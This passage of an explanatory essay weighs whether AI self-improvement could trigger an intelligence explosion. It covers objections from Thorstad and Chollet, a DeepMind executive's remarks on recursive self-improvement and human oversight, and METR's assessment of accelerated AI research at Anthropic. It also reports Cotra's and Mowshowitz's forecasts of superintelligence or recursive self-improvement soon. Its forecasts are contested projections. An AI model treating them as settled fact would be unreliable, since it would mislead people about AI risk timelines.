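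The philosopher David Thorstad thinks believers in an intelligence explosion have not met the burden of proof. He objects that ideas become harder to find, that one slow component can hold back a system, and that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in ability. Chess ratings have risen roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Estimates of r already account for the first objection, and Amdahl's law shows how much the second matters. The third again depends on the unit used to measure ability. On the usual chess scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

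Thorstad's objections remain strong against anyone who thinks self-improvement would inevitably cause an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good thought it unquestionably would, but the plausible range for r, from 0.5 to 2, supports neither his view nor Chollet's claim that an explosion is impossible.

Chollet's later work is consistent with his essay, in which AI helps civilisation to improve but does not escape its bottlenecks. According to The Decoder, he argued around the time GPT-4.5 was released that making models bigger was no longer producing real intelligence. His laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build AI that discovers new abstractions as it solves problems, adds them to a library, and so improves through experience. He hopes this AI will accelerate scientific progress.

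### What AI companies reported in late 2026

The leading AI companies now provide a direct but incomplete test. According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November that progress in recursive self-improvement had contributed to recent jumps in its models' capabilities and to faster releases. He added that Google would not give up human oversight entirely. His explanation of his own company's success is weaker evidence than a measurement by outsiders would be.

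Progress at Anthropic seems to have accelerated. The evaluation group METR examined the company for eleven weeks and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports these conclusions.

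Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as a sign that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration.

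A single doubling of speed does not show whether the acceleration will compound. If r is 0.5, adding enough AI researchers can still double the rate of progress for a while, but then each further improvement takes longer than the last. AI has also not yet replaced the people who direct the research, so the formula for fully automated research does not apply. GovAI thinks productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

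Computing power is also still growing, so it is hard to isolate how much software contributes. GovAI gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains in systems trained with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains in those trained with little. If researchers needed ever more computing power to find and use better algorithms, the loop could stall when the supply of chips stops growing. A company could test this by fixing the computing power for one line of research, letting AI do the work, and timing several successive doublings in efficiency.
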